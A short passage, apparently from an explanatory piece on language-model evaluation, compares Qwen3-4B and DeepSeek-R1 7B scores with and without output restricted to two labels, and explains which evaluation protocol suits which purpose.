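The results from Hasan and colleagues show why both numbers are needed. Qwen3-4B scored 56.9% with its output restricted to the two labels, while DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2% without that restriction. Most of the gap came from how the models had to reply. DeepSeek-R1 was right on about 52% of the questions it answered, and Qwen3-4B gave even fewer usable answers than DeepSeek-R1 before the team restricted its output.

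The first protocol suits a developer whose software will use a restricted answer field, because it tests the model the way the software will run it. The second is better for choosing a model whose replies people will read directly.
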